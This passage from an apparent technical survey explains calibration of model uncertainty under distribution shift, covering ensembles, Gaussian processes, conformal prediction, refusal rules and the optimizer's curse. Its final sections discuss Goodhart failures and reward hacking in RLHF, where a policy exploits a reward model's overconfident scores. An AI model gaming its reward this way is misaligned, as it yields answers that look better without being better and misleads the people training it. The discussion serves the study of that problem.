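In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (October 2026), Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati tested recalibration under two kinds of shift. They used ensembles of ten heteroscedastic networks to predict the energy of molecules from the positions of their atoms. An ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, so it grows when the networks disagree.

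For the first kind of shift, Tolloso and colleagues trained on the lower half of each molecule's energies and tested on shapes in the upper 45%. For the second, they left out 40% of the molecules. Some ensembles trained only on 5,000 highly accurate energies, while others trained first on 50,000 less accurate ones that took less computation. They fitted an isotonic map from predicted variance to squared error on 1,000 validation cases similar to the training data, and repeated everything on five splits of the data.

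The table gives the ENCE before and after recalibration. It is computed here from variances instead of standard deviations, so for an overconfident model it is larger than the version defined earlier.

| Test data | Accurate energies only | Cheap energies first |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar energies | 0.444 → 0.196 | 0.427 → 0.150 |
| Higher energies | 1.64 → 6.42 | 2.97 → 8.11 |
| Familiar molecules | 0.401 → 0.250 | 0.342 → 0.174 |
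| New molecules | 0.391 → 0.330 | 0.319 → 0.508 |

On familiar data, recalibration worked in all four cases. On new molecules, it improved calibration for one kind of ensemble and worsened it for the other. At higher energies, it made calibration much worse. If the ensemble was overconfident in every bin, the mean squared error was on average 2.6 times the predicted variance before recalibration (an ENCE of 1.64) and 7.4 times after.

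The isotonic map caused this because it is constant beyond the largest variance in the validation data. The original ensemble correctly predicted larger variances for many high-energy shapes, though they were still too small. The map reduced them to the largest value it had learned from familiar shapes. A map that continued to rise might have reduced them less, but the validation data could not have shown how steep it should be.

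The variance output also failed to generalize. During training on the accurate energies, it shrank along with the residuals on the training shapes. On unfamiliar data, the predicted variances were ten to a hundred times smaller than the squared errors. The reference energies contain no measurement noise, so the network could learn only how well it fitted its training data. Disagreement among the ten networks reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

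Even these results leave out the most extreme inputs. Tolloso and colleagues excluded 13 to 16 of the 5,000 high-energy test shapes in each split because each had two atoms closer together than any in the training or validation data. A single such shape could dominate a test set's score. They treat these shapes as outside the models' valid domain, which is reasonable for comparing methods. To apply the same rule, a user would first have to decide which measurement of the input to check.

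The ranking of the uncertainties remained much more reliable than their scale. For ensembles trained only on accurate energies, the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error was 0.32 at familiar energies and 0.56 at higher ones, where recalibration changed it only to 0.55. Tolloso and colleagues then added 500 of 2,500 available high-energy shapes to the training data. Choosing the most uncertain shapes reduced the error on other high-energy shapes by 0.8 to 2.5 meV per atom more than choosing at random. This gain was modest, since the errors had been 59 to 75 meV before this step, but it was consistent across both kinds of ensemble and all three measures of uncertainty.

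Uncertainties can thus be useful for choosing what to label even when they are far too small to serve as error bars. The fluorine experiment shows that they do not always give a useful ranking either. This may be because a new element, unlike higher-energy shapes, does not continue a pattern already present in the training data, in which errors grow with energy.

### Blood pressure from other hospitals

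Recalibration on familiar data does not always fail under shift. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) estimated blood pressure from the light signal of a pulse sensor. They trained networks on 416,880 ten-second recordings and fitted the recalibration on recordings from 45 other people. They then tested on four external data sets of 40 to 10,793 people each, none of which they had used for recalibration.

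They scored each interval by its width plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. Across the familiar and external data, conformal prediction and scaling by a constant gave the most consistent improvements, and isotonic recalibration was competitive in several cases. Recalibrated networks that had learned a variance gave the best results. Networks trained only on squared error needed recalibration before their uncertainties were useful in practice.

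The overlap between the data sets may explain this success. Systolic pressure averaged 115 mmHg (standard deviation 19) in the training source and between 121 and 134 mmHg in the external sets. Most external patients therefore had pressures that were common in the training data. Moulaeifard and colleagues point out that comparing pressures does not measure differences in the pulse signals, which are the network's input. They also recommend checking calibration on external data before relying on it. Such a check extends the range of data on which calibration has been tested, but only to the hospitals and sensors it includes.

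## Methods that widen uncertainty away from the data

Data cannot determine the variance at an input unlike any in the data, so a method that gives wider forecasts there has to take the width from an assumption. Neural networks, like other flexible models, are built on very few assumptions about how the data arise, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) traces their failures outside the training range to this lack.

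### Linear regression

Linear regression makes the strongest assumption, that the mean of the outcome is a straight line in the input. With n training inputs xᵢ averaging x̄ and noise of constant variance σ², the variance of a new outcome around the fitted line at input x is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The 1 comes from noise in the new outcome, the 1/n from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the centre of the data.

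In the earlier example, 100 inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of squares is 8.33, so at input 3 the bracket is 1 + 0.01 + 0.75 = 1.76, and the predictive standard deviation is √1.76 ≈ 1.33 times that of the noise, or 0.133. This is the right amount of uncertainty if the line continues, but if the outcome levels off at 1.5, the error is 11 standard deviations. More data from the same range makes this worse. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation at input 3 falls to 0.1004, and the same error is 15 standard deviations.

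A user who doubts that the relationship is linear can fit a curve instead. All three models below can represent the true line between 0 and 1, and their uncertainty is almost the same there.

| Fitted model | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Standard deviation at 3 | Error of 1.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.10 | 0.13 | 11 |
| Quadratic | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Cubic | 0.10 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

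The width at input 3 varies by a factor of 60, depending on which shapes the user was willing to consider.

Checking coverage does not settle the choice. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that leaving out one case at a time gives an estimate of the usual regression interval's true coverage, even if the linear model is wrong. The error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n. But the theorem applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones, and input 3 does not come from that distribution.

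### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the straight line with an assumption about smoothness. It treats the unknown function as random, with a prior mean and a prior variance s² at every input, and a kernel that says how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. After training, the variance of the function at x is

s² − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

where k(x) holds the covariances between the function at x and at the training inputs, and K the covariances among the training inputs. For a new outcome one adds the noise variance σ². Most common kernels are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the difference between two inputs, and fade to zero with distance. Far from the data k(x) is then close to zero, nothing is subtracted, and the variance returns to s². The predicted mean returns to the prior mean.

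The kernel's width determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance from the data, up to a limit set by the prior variance. With a single noise-free training point, a prior standard deviation of 2 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.94 at a distance of 0.5 from the point, 1.59 at a distance of 1 and 1.98 at a distance of 2. With a kernel of width 4, it is only 0.94 at a distance of 2.

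Both settings can be wrong. Suppose the kernel is narrow enough for input 3 to count as far from the data. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 2, the 90% interval at input 3 is about ±3.3, which contains the outcome whether the line continues to 3 or levels off at 1.5. If the prior instead matches the mean and spread of the training outcomes (0.5 and 0.31), the interval runs from about 0 to 1 and misses in both cases. Far from its data, this Gaussian process acts as a climatological forecaster, predicting the overall distribution of the training outcomes even where it no longer applies.

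*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports that, under the hardest shifts, the Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage of the methods compared but also the widest intervals. Their intervals averaged 0.56 and 0.67 of the range of the outcomes, against 0.15 to 0.41 for the other methods. On a naval propulsion data set, a Gaussian process covered every outcome with intervals twice as wide as the whole range, which the paper calls "a correct but useless statement". The kernel that did best on validation data from the familiar region was not the one that behaved well outside it, because the familiar data contain no information about how fast correlations fade beyond that region.

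Intervals that are too wide may still be better than intervals that are too narrow. Ensembles of decision trees predict a constant beyond their outermost split, and their intervals stay constant too. On data about the resistance of yacht hulls, which rises steeply at high speeds, every tree-based method in the benchmark had zero coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes fixing this by putting a Gaussian process in each leaf of the tree and giving it more weight as an input moves away from the leaf's data. The resulting tree then depends on the choice of kernel as well.

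### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They train several heteroscedastic networks, five by default, on the same data from different random initializations. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

Fitting the training outcomes makes the ensemble members' predictions similar near the data. Nothing forces the predictions to be similar elsewhere, and ensembles are used in the hope that they will differ most where they are most likely to be wrong. The table shows two possible ensembles at input 3, where the outcome is 1.5 and every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.1.

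| Members' means | Variance of the means | Ensemble's standard deviation | Error of 1.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.6 |
| 2.90, 2.95, 3.00, 3.05, 3.10 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 12 |

The second ensemble fails because its members make the same mistake. Each member's mean is the truth plus a shared error b plus its own error eₘ. Subtracting the ensemble's average from each member cancels b, so the members' disagreement depends only on the eₘ. Averaging more members reduces the effect of the eₘ on the forecast but does not reduce b. Members with the same architecture, data and loss can easily share an error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried training each network on a different random resample of the data, which would make the members differ more, but found that performance got worse.

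There is good evidence that networks share errors even on familiar data. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks to predict how people would label ambiguous photographs. More than 50 people had labelled each test photograph, so the true probabilities were approximately known. The variance among the networks, summed over the possible labels, was 0.014, while the squared error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, with scrambled pixels and noisier labels, the error rose to 0.148 and the variance stayed at 0.014.

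Ensembles usually beat a single network. On a toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most away from the training data. In the image experiments of Gustafsson and colleagues, ensembles often had the best coverage, though it was still well below 90% under most shifts. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) used the same kind of cubic curve, with 40 training inputs between −4 and 4, and tested predictions from −8 to 8. A mixture of normal distributions gave good intervals inside the training range but missed outcomes outside it, while the paper's own method enclosed them. That method calibrates on points at a full range of distances from the training data, with enough of them near the edge of the training range, so its success presumably depends on errors continuing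 to grow beyond the edge as they do near it.

### Conformal prediction with density-ratio weights

Split conformal prediction takes its interval width from held-out residuals, which makes it valid only for cases like the held-out ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend it to shifted inputs by importance weighting, which needs an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes. Their method has four steps:

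1. Give each held-out case its importance weight w(Xᵢ), the density of its input in use over that in the held-out data.
2. Give the new input x its own weight w(x), and divide all the weights by their total.
3. Assign each held-out case's share to its absolute residual, and the new case's share to infinity, because its residual is unknown.
4. For a 90% interval, use the smallest half-width at which the accumulated shares reach 90%.

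They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, over 5,000 random splits. When they resampled the test cases to shift the inputs, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes and weighted ones covered 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the weights, but one can estimate them by training a classifier to tell held-out inputs from new ones. Coverage was 91.0% with estimated weights.

The interval becomes infinite when the new case's share exceeds 10%, because the held-out residuals' shares then total less than 90%. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states this condition for any level. The table applies the condition to model A from the earlier example, with 1,000 held-out cases. In use, 40% of cases are near input 3, where the model predicts 3 and the outcome is about 1.5.

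| Held-out cases near input 3 | Weight of a case there | New case's share | 90% interval at input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 3.8% | 3 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 400 | 29% | infinite |
| 0, outside the support | infinite | 100% | infinite |

With ten relevant cases, the method widens the interval tenfold because of errors the model made on those cases. It also gives inputs between 0 and 1 almost the same half-width, about 1.6, though they need only 0.16. The guarantee still holds only on average over inputs.

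The theorem no longer applies in the last row, since it requires that the held-out distribution put probability wherever the new one does. Without further assumptions, an infinite interval is still the only justified one. For any finite interval at input 3, the data from 0 to 1 could be exactly the same and every outcome at input 3 could still lie outside the interval. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns that conformal intervals in general do not control extrapolation beyond the support of the calibration data.

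Estimated weights can hide a lack of comparable data. In about 2% of cases, Tibshirani and colleagues' random forest gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the new distribution, which implies an infinite weight. To avoid numerical problems, they capped the probability at 0.99, and so the weight at 99. The cap was harmless in their experiment, where the shifted cases came from the same pool of data. But with 1,000 held-out cases whose weights average 1, a weight of 99 is 9% of the total, which is just small enough for a finite 90% interval. An input with no comparable cases would then get an ordinary-looking interval.

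### Pair prediction

A forecast of 50% heads can mean that a coin is fair, or that the model cannot distinguish a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time. Flipping many coins once each looks the same in both cases, but flipping each coin twice reveals the difference. If the coins are fair, the probability of heads on the second flip is still 50% after heads on the first. If they are biased, heads on the first flip makes it likely that the coin is the 90% kind, so the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

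Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They collect two independent outcomes for each input and train a model to predict the pair, so that it sees one outcome while predicting the other. The estimated variance of the true probability around the model's forecast is

V = p(heads) × [p(heads, given that the first flip was heads) − p(heads)]

For the biased coins this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is correct because the true probabilities are 0.4 away from the forecast and 0.4² = 0.16. For fair coins it is zero. The paper proves that V is right on average whenever the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated. So if the model reports 50% and V = 0.0005 for a group of coins, at least 95% of them have a true probability between 40% and 60%, since √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1.

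Pairs also avoid the argument that no data set can certify individual calibration. That argument depends on a world with fixed outcomes looking the same as a noisy one. With two outcomes per input, the worlds can be distinguished, because the outcomes always agree in the fixed world but can differ in the noisy one. The resulting guarantees still hold only on average over inputs, not for each one.

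The next table gives the results on the ambiguous photographs. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The models without pair prediction were trained on the same two labels per image, as separate examples.

| Method | Estimated → actual squared error | Same, on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 → 0.053 | 0.014 → 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 → 0.052 | 0.033 → 0.145 |
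| Ordinary network, pairs | 0.052 → 0.068 | 0.134 → 0.154 |
| SNGP, pairs | 0.054 → 0.052 | 0.153 → 0.150 |

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regression. The network predicts a normal distribution for one outcome, then takes a value for that outcome as an extra input and predicts a distribution for a second. The covariance between the two predicted outcomes measures the model's ignorance. Suppose a weather model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of evening, which lead to average maxima of 18°C and 22°C, both with a noise variance of 4. A calibrated forecast has a variance of 8. Two outcomes from the same kind of evening have a covariance of 4, which is the variance of the two averages, and the remaining 4 is noise. Training on the same outcome twice, instead of on two independent ones, makes the covariance 8,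 so it no longer separates ignorance from noise.

The covariance detects only ignorance about the mean. In the constant forecaster example, the true mean is 0 for both quiet and noisy inputs, so the covariance is zero even though the forecast is wrong for every input. The squares of the two outcomes would still be correlated, so the pairs contain information about the variance that the covariance does not use.

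In a wind tunnel, Foglia and colleagues measured the forces on a wing section at four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second, then tested the network at 4.7. The share of variance it explained fell from 0.99 to 0.83, and the average size of the covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, though with a spread of 0.0098 over five runs. They also predicted the noise of drone propellers with two to five blades:

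| Propeller left out of training | Explained variance, training → test | Covariance, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Two blades | 0.97 → 0.77 | 0.024 → 0.056 |
| Three blades | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.026 → 0.040 |

The covariance rose more for two blades, which lie outside the range of the remaining propellers, than for three, which lie inside it.

These results are encouraging, but the theorems do not explain them. The theorems assume a calibrated model, and Foglia and colleagues state that the method has no guarantees outside the training distribution. They argue that a high covariance is still a warning there, because independent outcomes at one input cannot be correlated. A low covariance is not reliable reassurance, because the network was trained on no pairs of outcomes at input 3, which leaves its covariance there as unconstrained as its variance. Many data sets also cannot supply two outcomes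 for the same input, because an event such as a particular evening happens only once.

### CLEAR: separate scales for noise and ignorance

Scaling multiplies the whole standard deviation by one constant, even if a model estimates noise well and ignorance badly. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use two constants. Their interval extends on each side of the prediction by

γ₁ × (estimated noise) + γ₂ × (estimated ignorance)

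The noise estimate comes from quantile regression on the residuals, and the ignorance estimate comes from the spread of 100 models trained on random resamples of the data. The method tests more than 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁ between 0 and 100, and for each one it sets γ₁ to give the right coverage on validation data. It then uses the ratio with the lowest pinball loss.

On 17 data sets, calibrated 95% intervals that used only the spread were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those that used only ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider. But quantile regression on the residuals, without any estimate of ignorance, gave intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's, with a pinball loss 9.4% higher. Much of CLEAR's gain over ordinary quantile regression therefore comes from a better estimate of the noise.

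The chosen ratio, λ, varies with the data as expected. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, it was 0.64 when the models used only two features, which made much of the variation look like noise. It was 100, the highest value allowed, when the models used all the features but only a fifth of the training data.

Those experiments split the data at random, so they don't test extrapolation. Azizi and colleagues came closer with a simulation whose inputs followed a normal distribution. They measured the coverage of 90% intervals at increasing distances from the centre. Where data were sparse, intervals based on the noise estimate alone covered too little, and those based on the spread alone became too wide. CLEAR's coverage stayed near 90% throughout. However, the simulation didn't test regions with no data, and CLEAR still needs a way to set the ratio λ.

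Suppose that all validation cases have a noise estimate of 1 and a spread of 0.2, while an unfamiliar input has a noise estimate of 1 and a spread of 3. The following settings give identical intervals on the validation cases, so no score can choose between them:

| λ | γ₁ | Half-width, validation cases | Half-width, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
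| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

In real data, the spread varies between validation cases, which lets CLEAR learn the ratio. The method then assumes that the relation between spread and error also holds outside the data. If the models share an error there, the spread is small and no reasonable ratio makes the interval wide enough.

### Refusing to predict

When no finite interval is justified, a system can decline to give one. The simplest rule for the running example is to refuse any input outside the range 0 to 1. When an input has many measurements, each value can be within its range in the data while the combination is unfamiliar, so most rules refuse an input when a score for uncertainty or unfamiliarity passes a cut-off. The density rule that Gustafsson and colleagues tested on images was of this kind, but it mostly did not restore coverage on real images.

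For discrete outcomes, pair prediction gives a rule for accepting or rejecting answers, with a guarantee. Johnson and colleagues define the confidence in an answer as its probability divided by its probability once the model has been shown that same answer. For heads with the biased coins, the confidence is 0.5/0.82 = 0.61. If the model is calibrated on pairs and answers only when the confidence is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that never occur in reality. They tested the rule on a model that imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model was shown this only half the time. When the unsafe patch was hidden, the rule rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it.

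The guarantee fails when the model is not calibrated. A calibrated model's confidence cannot exceed 1, but in another experiment, where a language model answered questions about the digits of π, some malformed answers had a confidence of around 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest refusing to answer whenever the confidence is far above or below 1.

A refusal rule depends on its uncertainty measure, and *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that common measures can stop changing as inputs become less familiar. The theorem applies to classifiers built from rectified linear units. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If a single measurement keeps increasing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score for each class changes linearly with that measurement. The softmax function, which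 converts scores into probabilities, flattens out for extreme scores, so the probabilities approach fixed values. If the scores have different slopes, the probability of one class approaches 1. For two classes whose scores differ by 2x − 1, the favoured class has a probability of 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 3 and 99.9999994% at x = 10.

The theorem extends to ensembles and to networks that randomly switch off units at each prediction. It covers four measures of uncertainty: the highest class probability, the variance between members, the entropy of the average forecast, and the mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. All four converge to constants as the input moves away from the data. The proof requires every score to depend on every measurement in the final region. This fails, for example, when the input moves parallel to a boundary between two classes.

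Under the theorem, the uncertainty stops changing far from the data, but it can level off at a high value. If three of five members end up predicting one class and two predict another, the ensemble remains clearly uncertain however far the input moves. But if all the members end up predicting the same class, the prediction for an extremely distant input is as certain as for the clearest training example, and no cut-off can separate the two. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on synthetic data, an ensemble trained to have diverse members showed less of this problem.

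This result does not apply to regression networks because they have no softmax. Far from the data, each member's mean is a straight line. Unless the slopes are equal, the disagreement keeps growing and a cut-off will eventually take effect, though possibly too late. Suppose the members of the second ensemble above all predict 1 at input 1 and continue in straight lines through their predictions at input 3. A cut-off that rejects predictions with a standard deviation above 0.2 then takes effect only beyond input 5.9. At that input, the ensemble predicts 5.9 and the outcome is 1.5.

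## Whether calibration can serve as a safety criterion

Refusal rules, alarms and handovers to a human operator work only if the model's uncertainty is right. This suggests an argument for using calibration as a criterion of safety:

1. A system is safer if it warns its users when it may be wrong.
2. Calibration makes these warnings accurate.
3. Calibration is therefore evidence of safety.

### The case for calibration

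In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rudner and Toner (2024) argue for systems that "know what they don't know". For example, an autonomous vehicle could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle, so that it would be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not.

A system can also use its uncertainty to decline the hardest cases. Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, counts this among the field's main goals because a classifier that abstains can keep its accuracy high on the remaining cases. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 80 of them in the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 20 errors in 800 cases, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5%.

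For the second premise, Rudner and Toner describe a model that estimates the chance of retinal disease from an eye scan. If the model is calibrated, a doctor can treat a patient with a 30% chance differently from one with a 0.1% chance, although a yes-or-no classifier would label both healthy. A 2021 reading note on the method of Kuleshov and colleagues similarly argues that, for regression, overall test error may be enough where mistakes are tolerable, but calibrated uncertainty probably matters wherever they are serious.

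Rudner and Toner warn that a seemingly calibrated model may not stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data, and that developers cannot expose a system to every situation in advance. They regard uncertainty estimates as an additional layer of safety that must not create a false sense of confidence.

### Warnings, averages and costs

The first premise holds only if someone can act on the warning. An alarm in a car is of little use if the driver has no time to take over. Even if its probabilities are accurate, a system that warns whenever the chance of failure is 5% will produce false alarms in 95% of its warnings, and users may learn to ignore them. Rudner and Toner therefore stress interface design and user training. Some harms are also unrelated to prediction errors. For example, a calibrated model can be dangerous because it correctly forecasts which customers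 a fraudster can deceive.

The second premise is true only on average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have retinal disease, and a doctor refers everyone whose predicted chance of having it is at least 20%. Both models below are calibrated.

| Model | Forecasts | Diseased patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% for everyone | 0 of 100 |
| Informative | 45% for 200 patients, 1.25% for 800 | 90 of 100 |

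The constant model's probabilities are accurate, but it never gives the doctor a reason to act.

Calibration scores also do not account for the cost of each error, although Vischia (2025) notes in a tutorial that costs drive decisions in safety-critical settings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prediction intervals miss their outcomes. If every miss costs €100, the total is €10,000. If one of them costs €1 million instead, the total is about €1.01 million, but coverage is 90% in both cases.

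A user can combine calibrated probabilities with costs to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. A €1,000 precaution that would prevent a €1 million accident is worth taking whenever the chance of the accident is above 0.1%. But checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. After n cases without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free cases, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Decision calibration accounts for costs, but only for decisions and losses specified in advance.

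### Choosing the best of a hundred options

Even accurate coverage provides little information about an input that someone chose because of its forecast. Suppose an engineer compares 100 designs, all with a true value of 0. A model estimates each value with independent N(0, 1) noise, and its forecast is N(estimate, 1). The PIT is Φ(0 − estimate), which is uniform, so the forecasts are quantile-calibrated and 90% of the 90% intervals contain the true value.

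The engineer now picks the design with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 standard normal numbers is about 2.5 on average, so the model predicts about 2.5 for a design worth 0. Its 90% interval extends 1.645 on either side of the estimate, so it contains 0 only if no estimate is above 1.645. Each estimate meets this condition with probability 0.95, which gives

P(the chosen design's interval contains the truth) = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

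This effect is called the optimizer's curse. The errors average zero over all the designs, but the engineer tends to choose designs with large positive errors.

Here the engineer is only disappointed, because every design is equally good. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the engineer can also choose a worse design. Suppose the engineer knows that one further design is worth exactly 1. Against a single noisy alternative, the engineer picks the better design 84% of the time. With ten alternatives, this falls to 18%, and with a hundred it practically never happens. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* illustrates the same effect, and strong optimization there eventually does worse than random sampling. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which shows that the best-looking option can be predictably the wrong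 one if reliability varies enough between options.

### When distribution calibration removes the bias

Quantile calibration allows this bias because it pools high and low forecasts. Distribution calibration, which Kuleshov and Deshpande aim for, must hold separately for each forecast. Every design with the forecast N(2.5, 1) has a true value of 0, so the forecasts are not distribution-calibrated. Exact recalibration would replace every forecast with 0, so no design would look better than another.

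Now suppose the true values vary between designs and follow N(0, 1). Half of the variance of the estimates is then noise, so designs with estimate e have true values that average e/2. The distribution-calibrated forecast is N(e/2, ½).

| | Forecast N(e, 1) | Forecast N(e/2, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals, all designs | 90% | 90% |
| Average prediction for the best-looking of 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
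| Average true value of that design | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Coverage for that design | 43% | 90% |

The correction works for any choice based only on the forecasts, provided that the cases are independent draws from the data distribution. The other designs' forecasts then contain no information about the chosen design's value, so this value still follows the distribution forecast for it.

The bias returns when the options are not independent. Suppose the 100 options are variants of one design and share one true value, again drawn from N(0, 1). Each forecast N(e/2, ½) is still distribution-calibrated on its own. But the highest prediction averages 1.25 while the true value averages 0, and the 90% interval for the variant with the highest prediction covers the true value only 43% of the time. Alternative answers to the same question may well be related in this way.

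There is a weaker guarantee that does not need independence. If K candidates each come from the tested distribution, the chosen one can be a bad case only if at least one of the K is bad. Therefore

P(the chosen case is bad) ≤ K × P(a random case is bad)

For the hundred designs, 99.9% intervals miss 0.1% of all the true values, so they can miss the chosen design's value at most 10% of the time. They actually miss it 4.9% of the time. Good calibration far into the tails can thus make a limited search safe, but the bound is useless once the number of designs, K, is large enough.

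### Search over arbitrary inputs

An optimizer that constructs its own inputs is not limited to draws from the data distribution. The *AISC team report* on limiting how hard AI systems optimize observes that optimal actions usually lead away from the regions where designers have a lot of data about true value.

Models A and B from the earlier example show the consequences. Both are individually calibrated for inputs from 0 to 1, where the outcome equals the input plus noise. Suppose this time that the outcome keeps rising until input 1.5 and then falls at the same rate. An optimizer picks the input from 0 to 3 that maximizes the predicted mean minus λ times the predicted standard deviation. Model A's predicted standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere, while Model B's grows exponentially beyond input 1 and reaches 2 at input 3.

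| Model | λ | Chosen input and predicted mean | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2.26 | 0.74 |
| B | 3 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Penalizing uncertainty does nothing for model A, because its standard deviation is constant. For model B, a moderate penalty gives nearly the best outcome, while a large one keeps the optimizer at the edge of the data. Forecasts outside the support do not affect any kind of calibration, so distribution calibration cannot remove the bias here, and no test on inputs from 0 to 1 can identify the best λ.

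### Objections from alignment research

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have raised two objections to relying on calibration. The first is that calibration concerns only outputs for which data exist. For example, a developer may want to know how far a model's internal concept of human welfare remains valid, but has no set of correct answers to compare it with.

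Second, calibration is not robust to search. When a network's output serves as both its prediction and its measure of uncertainty, a search for good outputs should be especially likely to find strange ones that the network wrongly rates highly. Other measures of uncertainty are also vulnerable to search, so this objection is partly a matter of degree. A system can avoid the problem by generating typical outputs instead of searching for the highest-scoring ones, but this has significant drawbacks.

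According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes two ways that optimizing an imperfect measure can fail. In "regressional Goodhart", choosing the highest estimate also selects for noise, as with the hundred designs. Demski thinks calibration largely addresses this, because a calibrated learner that has seen many high estimates turn out too high will lower later ones. In "extremal Goodhart", optimization leads to extreme values where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Calibration does not solve this, because the learner has rarely encountered such values.

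Demski was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proposal that an AI system should explicitly represent its uncertainty about the goal as a probability distribution over possible goals. Demski objects that maximizing the average over these goals can still sacrifice the right one. Suppose the right goal has a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. An action that scores −10 on the right goal and +10 on the wrong one has an average of +2, which beats a compromise that scores +1 on both. One participant in the discussion replied that the loss would be limited if the right goal steeply penalized losing anything essential, but accepted that such extra information makes the problem smaller and may not remove it.

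Demski points to quantilization as a partial remedy. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top share q of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. If a share e of ordinary options is disastrous, the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most e/q. With e = 0.01% and q = 1%, that chance is at most 1%. Demski likes that this approach allows more optimization when there is more certainty about the goal.

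### Reward models

Reward models are the main practical case of a predictor under optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but the answers do not improve.

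According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 limit reward hacking with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's answers move away from those of a reference model. Unlike a penalty on the reward model's uncertainty, the KL penalty does not depend on how reliable the reward model is for a particular answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty by imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a cost for departing from the predicted distribution. For a predicted reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst case is

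effective reward = μ − σ² / (2β)

where a larger β makes departures more costly. With β = 1, an answer with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has an effective reward of 1.9, and one with μ = 3 and σ = 2 has an effective reward of 1. But if the reward model wrongly reports σ = 0.5 for the second answer too, its effective reward is 2.9 and the policy will prefer it. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the variance has to track true epistemic uncertainty, and that calibration "becomes essential" once the theory fixes the size of the penalty. The calibration that matters here is on the answers the policy will find, which a test on existing comparisons cannot establish.

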